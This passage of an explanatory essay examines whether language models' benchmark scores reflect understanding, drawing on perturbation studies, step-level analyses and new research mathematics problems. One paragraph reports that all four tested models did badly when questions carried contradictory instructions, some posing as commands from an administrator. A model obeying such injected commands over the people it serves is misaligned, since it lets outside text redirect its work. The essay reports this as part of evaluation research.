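| Open-ended | 269 | 45.9% | 8.7% |
| All | 1,018 | 63.3% | 39.0% |

On fill-in-the-blank questions, the score for answers with reasons is higher than the score for answers alone. This would be impossible if a question counted only when both the answer and the reason were right, so the marking must give partial credit. GPT-4 Turbo's 39% is therefore not the share of questions on which it got both right.

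Open-ended questions also account for 40% of the total gap, although a good open-ended answer already contains much of the explanation. Without them, the scores would be 69.6% and 49.9%. The remaining 20-point gap still suggests that many correct answers came with poor reasons, particularly on multiple choice, where GPT-4 Turbo lost over 30 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Ananya describes a similar finding in arithmetic. The researcher Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked each step as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 multiplied numbers, and found that the final product was sometimes right even though the steps were wrong. An instructor who saw this in a student's work would suspect copying. In a model, the most likely cause is a memorised product, but the written steps may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Faulty reasoning is good grounds for doubting that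 a model understands the subject, but it doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

### Changing the questions

Altered questions directly test whether a model performs reliably. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark.

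In one question with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
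| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

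The scores for new names and numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.1 points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of those eight. If a model sets up a problem correctly but gets a long multiplication wrong, the mistake doesn't show that it was copying a pattern.

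A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a drop. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than three points, so the test could miss a real fall of five. Twenty-one models' scores moved in the same direction, which is suggestive, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their own results would not be significant under some statistical assumptions. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their study doesn't settle the question for larger models.

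The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, by about 32 points for GPT-4o. But some of these questions, though not the kiwi one, are flawed. In one, loaves are $9 and muffins are $3, and the solver must find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful reader might have done the same, because the "if" makes no sense unless the donation matters.

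Huang and colleagues altered 279 competition problems and tested 18 models on the altered versions. The method that solves the original problem still works on the simple versions but not on the hard ones.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
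| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath seems to have relied on memorisation. It scored 32.3% on problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% on problems from the test set. After simple alterations to the problems, it scored 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. The two reasoning models, by contrast, did about as well on the simply altered problems as on the originals.

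All 18 models scored lower on the hard versions, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can't solve every problem would score lower on harder ones. To see how much of the drop came from misapplied methods, they inspected 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions. On the hard version of the problem about three presenters at a round table, Claude was right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the other ten, it gave the original problem's answer, 1/12, instead of 1/36.

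If 40% applies to all 60 of o1-mini's failures on the hard versions, the model failed about 24 problems, or 9% of the set, because it misapplied a method. On that estimate, pattern matching was a real weakness of a strong model in early 2025 but accounts for less than half of o1-mini's failures. Some models did worse on the hard version when the prompt included the original problem and its solution.

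Students may show the same drops. Children often combine whatever numbers a word problem contains, and most university students have at some point used a method from an old exam on a new question it didn't fit. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a grade-school student with real understanding would not vary so much when only names change, but they did not test any students. Huang and colleagues reported no student scores either. Without such scores, a drop shows that a model does not perform reliably, but not that it is less reliable than the people who pass the same exams.

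More recent models seem to handle surface changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 school questions into 4,473 tests with paraphrases, typing errors, odd layouts, irrelevant sentences, contradictory instructions and other changes. The stronger models among the four tested handled rewording, errors and layout well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context, but the older and smaller GPT-4o mini failed to.

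All four models did badly when the question came with contradictory instructions. Some of these suggested the wrong operation, and others were commands presented as coming from an administrator. A model may understand the arithmetic and still obey such a command, so these results are better evidence of whose instructions a model follows than of what it knows.

### Losing track of a long solution

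To examine failures on CFE-Bench in more detail, Gao and colleagues took the questions that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and split each reference solution into a sequence of small steps, each with its own question and answer. A model proposed the steps and people checked them. The failed text questions had an average of 10.9 steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini received the original question, all the earlier steps with their answers, and the question for the next step. Its accuracy on most steps was about 80% to 90%. So it usually had the knowledge needed for each step, even when it had failed the full question.

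Small error rates add up over a long solution. If a model gets each of 10.9 steps right with probability 0.85, its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one, it gets through the whole solution with probability

$$0.85^{10.9} \approx 0.17.$$

If Gemini gets each step right 80% of the time, it has about a 9% chance of getting every step right. At 90% per step, the chance is about 32%. Errors at individual steps are therefore enough to explain most of the failures, even if Gemini is not missing any concept. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers told Gemini what the next step was, while in an exam it would have to find the step itself.

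The second experiment tested whether finding the steps was the problem. The researchers gave Gemini different kinds of help and checked the final answer:

- the early steps, with both questions and answers
- the same steps with the questions only
- a single step with its question and answer
- a single step with its question only

Giving one step question with its answer helped nearly as much as giving a long list of step questions without answers, while giving one question without its answer helped little. Including the answers made the most difference in the middle of a solution, where a step often combines several earlier results.

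In the problem about the block and the puck, for example, the key result is that the distance to the wall multiplied by the difference in speeds, $\ell(v - V)$, stays constant. A student who knows this can finish in a few lines. The hint "Find a quantity that stays the same after every collision" is useful but leaves the hardest algebra to do.

Gao and colleagues conclude that Gemini's main difficulty is deriving correct intermediate results and keeping track of them. That seems right, but the large gains in the middle of the solutions are better evidence for it than the gains near the end. The answer to a late step can be close to the final answer, so supplying it makes the question much easier for anyone.

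Gemini's solutions were 14% longer than the instructors' on text questions and 18% longer on questions with pictures. The researchers treat the extra steps as extra chances to go wrong, but some may be checks, which would make mistakes less likely.

Whether a model notices a wrong intermediate result also matters. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mathematical errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Accuracy fell by 56% for the small Gemma 3 4B, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B, and did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude got 98% right without the errors, so the questions were easy for it, and recovering from a mistake in a long physics derivation is probably harder.

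In these failures, Gemini could do most of the individual steps but didn't reach the end, which looks very different from getting a right answer for the wrong reason. An instructor who saw this in a student would say the student knew the material but couldn't yet be relied on with long problems.

### Problems with no published answer

The strongest evidence against mere recall comes from questions whose answers no academic journal had explicitly published. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 such research-level questions for the benchmark in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, led by Christian Stump of Ruhr University Bochum. The mathematicians knew the answers. The university's announcement of the results, *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems*, compares the questions' difficulty to that of questions in doctoral dissertations.

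Contributors had to choose answers that nobody could realistically guess and avoid problems that a computer algebra system could settle alone. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models got it right. They then tested models in four stages:

| Date (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Unsolved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
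| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 7, in 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The May results are the clearest evidence against recall. The mathematicians wrote most of the questions at a workshop on 11 to 13 May, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so the model can't have seen those questions in training. It solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt without web search. In the next stage, it solved 75 in at least one of 20 attempts.

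During the tests, question authors corrected four of their answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A model that had copied the authors' answers would have repeated their mistakes.

The September score of 91 is weaker evidence because the questions had been public since June and the models could search the web. The organisers expect later models to do better on this collection regardless of mathematical ability, as the research behind the questions enters their training data.

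The same results show that the models were far from reliable. Over its 20 attempts, GPT-5.5 got 27 questions right every time, 25 wrong every time, and 48 right only sometimes. A student who needed up to 20 tries at a question would not pass an exam. GPT-5.5 Pro was steadier and got 69 questions right in all three of its attempts.

A new question is not enough to test understanding if its answer follows quickly from published work. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a set of ten research problems, discarded one candidate because a model's response immediately reduced it to a known result. It dropped another at the request of the problem's author, after a model's literature search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. Similar checks would suit a course exam, but they could not remove every question that follows from a textbook, because the exam is meant to test the textbook's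 contents.

A model cannot copy the answer to an open problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The literature contained the conjecture but no disproof, so repeating it would have given the wrong answer.

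In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean can verify.

These proofs show that the best models can do much more than reproduce solutions. The models may still be pattern matching in a looser sense, by combining known techniques in new ways, but human mathematicians do this too, and nobody takes it as a sign that they don't understand mathematics. The proofs are also successes that a company chose to publish, so they reveal little about how often a model fails. And they come from particular models, some of which the public can't use, so the model a student uses may not be able to do the same.

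### What a course score predicts

Psychologists face the same problem when they use a questionnaire to measure a trait that nobody can see. They ask about its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to benchmarks. He points out that people who rely on a model want to know whether it can do mathematics, not how it did on one set of mathematics questions.

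A practical way to check construct validity is to see what else the score predicts. If a physics mark measures understanding, it should predict success on new physics problems, including unfamiliar ones, and on work that uses physics.

A course score should predict well how a model does on other questions from the same source, provided the model saw none of them in training. For strong models, the score should also hold up when the names, numbers or wording change, as ChatGPT's did on the reused homework problems in the Illinois control final.

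The prediction is less reliable when the question needs a different method, as the results on hard versions show. It is also weak on whether a model will notice that a question has no answer, an ability most exams never test. In Golsefid's tests, all four models reliably refused when a question left out necessary information or cited invented evidence, but did badly when its premise was impossible. For example, a model that answers −10 when asked how many of 20 loaves are left after a baker sells 30 has subtracted correctly but failed to notice that the sale is impossible.

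*Soohak* (2026), a set of 439 mathematics problems written by 64 mathematicians, includes some that are deliberately ill-posed. No model recognised more than half of these. Students might not do much better, since exams teach them to assume that every question has an answer and rarely reward them for saying otherwise. A course score can't predict whether a model or a student will notice an ill-posed question, but this ability matters when someone asks a model a confused question outside an exam.

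Scores also don't always carry over to harder work in the same subject. In *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 research problems in mathematics, every leading model scored below 10% in April 2026, even with code and web search. The same models, or closely related ones, had nearly perfect scores on AIME, a competition for American high school students. Newer models have improved quickly and already passed 10%, but the gap shows that AIME scores were a poor guide to performance on the research problems.

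People trust exam marks partly because different tests of a subject tend to agree, but agreement between benchmarks is harder to interpret. Kearns found that a model's size predicts its scores so strongly that methods for extracting separate abilities from many benchmarks mostly measure size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on a law benchmark and a physics benchmark can rise together even if neither measures a general ability to reason. A course score may therefore predict other scores well across models of very different sizes but poorly for two models of similar strength.

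In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes giving six recent models tasks from its own work and marking the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

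Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On the work tasks, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

A model that does worse than a professional researcher may still understand a course, since most students with top marks would do worse too. But Epoch's tasks require people to choose what to investigate, judge their own drafts and decide when the work is finished, while an exam's author has usually made those decisions before the student sees the questions. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do such work would learn more from a few real tasks, marked by someone who does the job, than from another set of exam questions.
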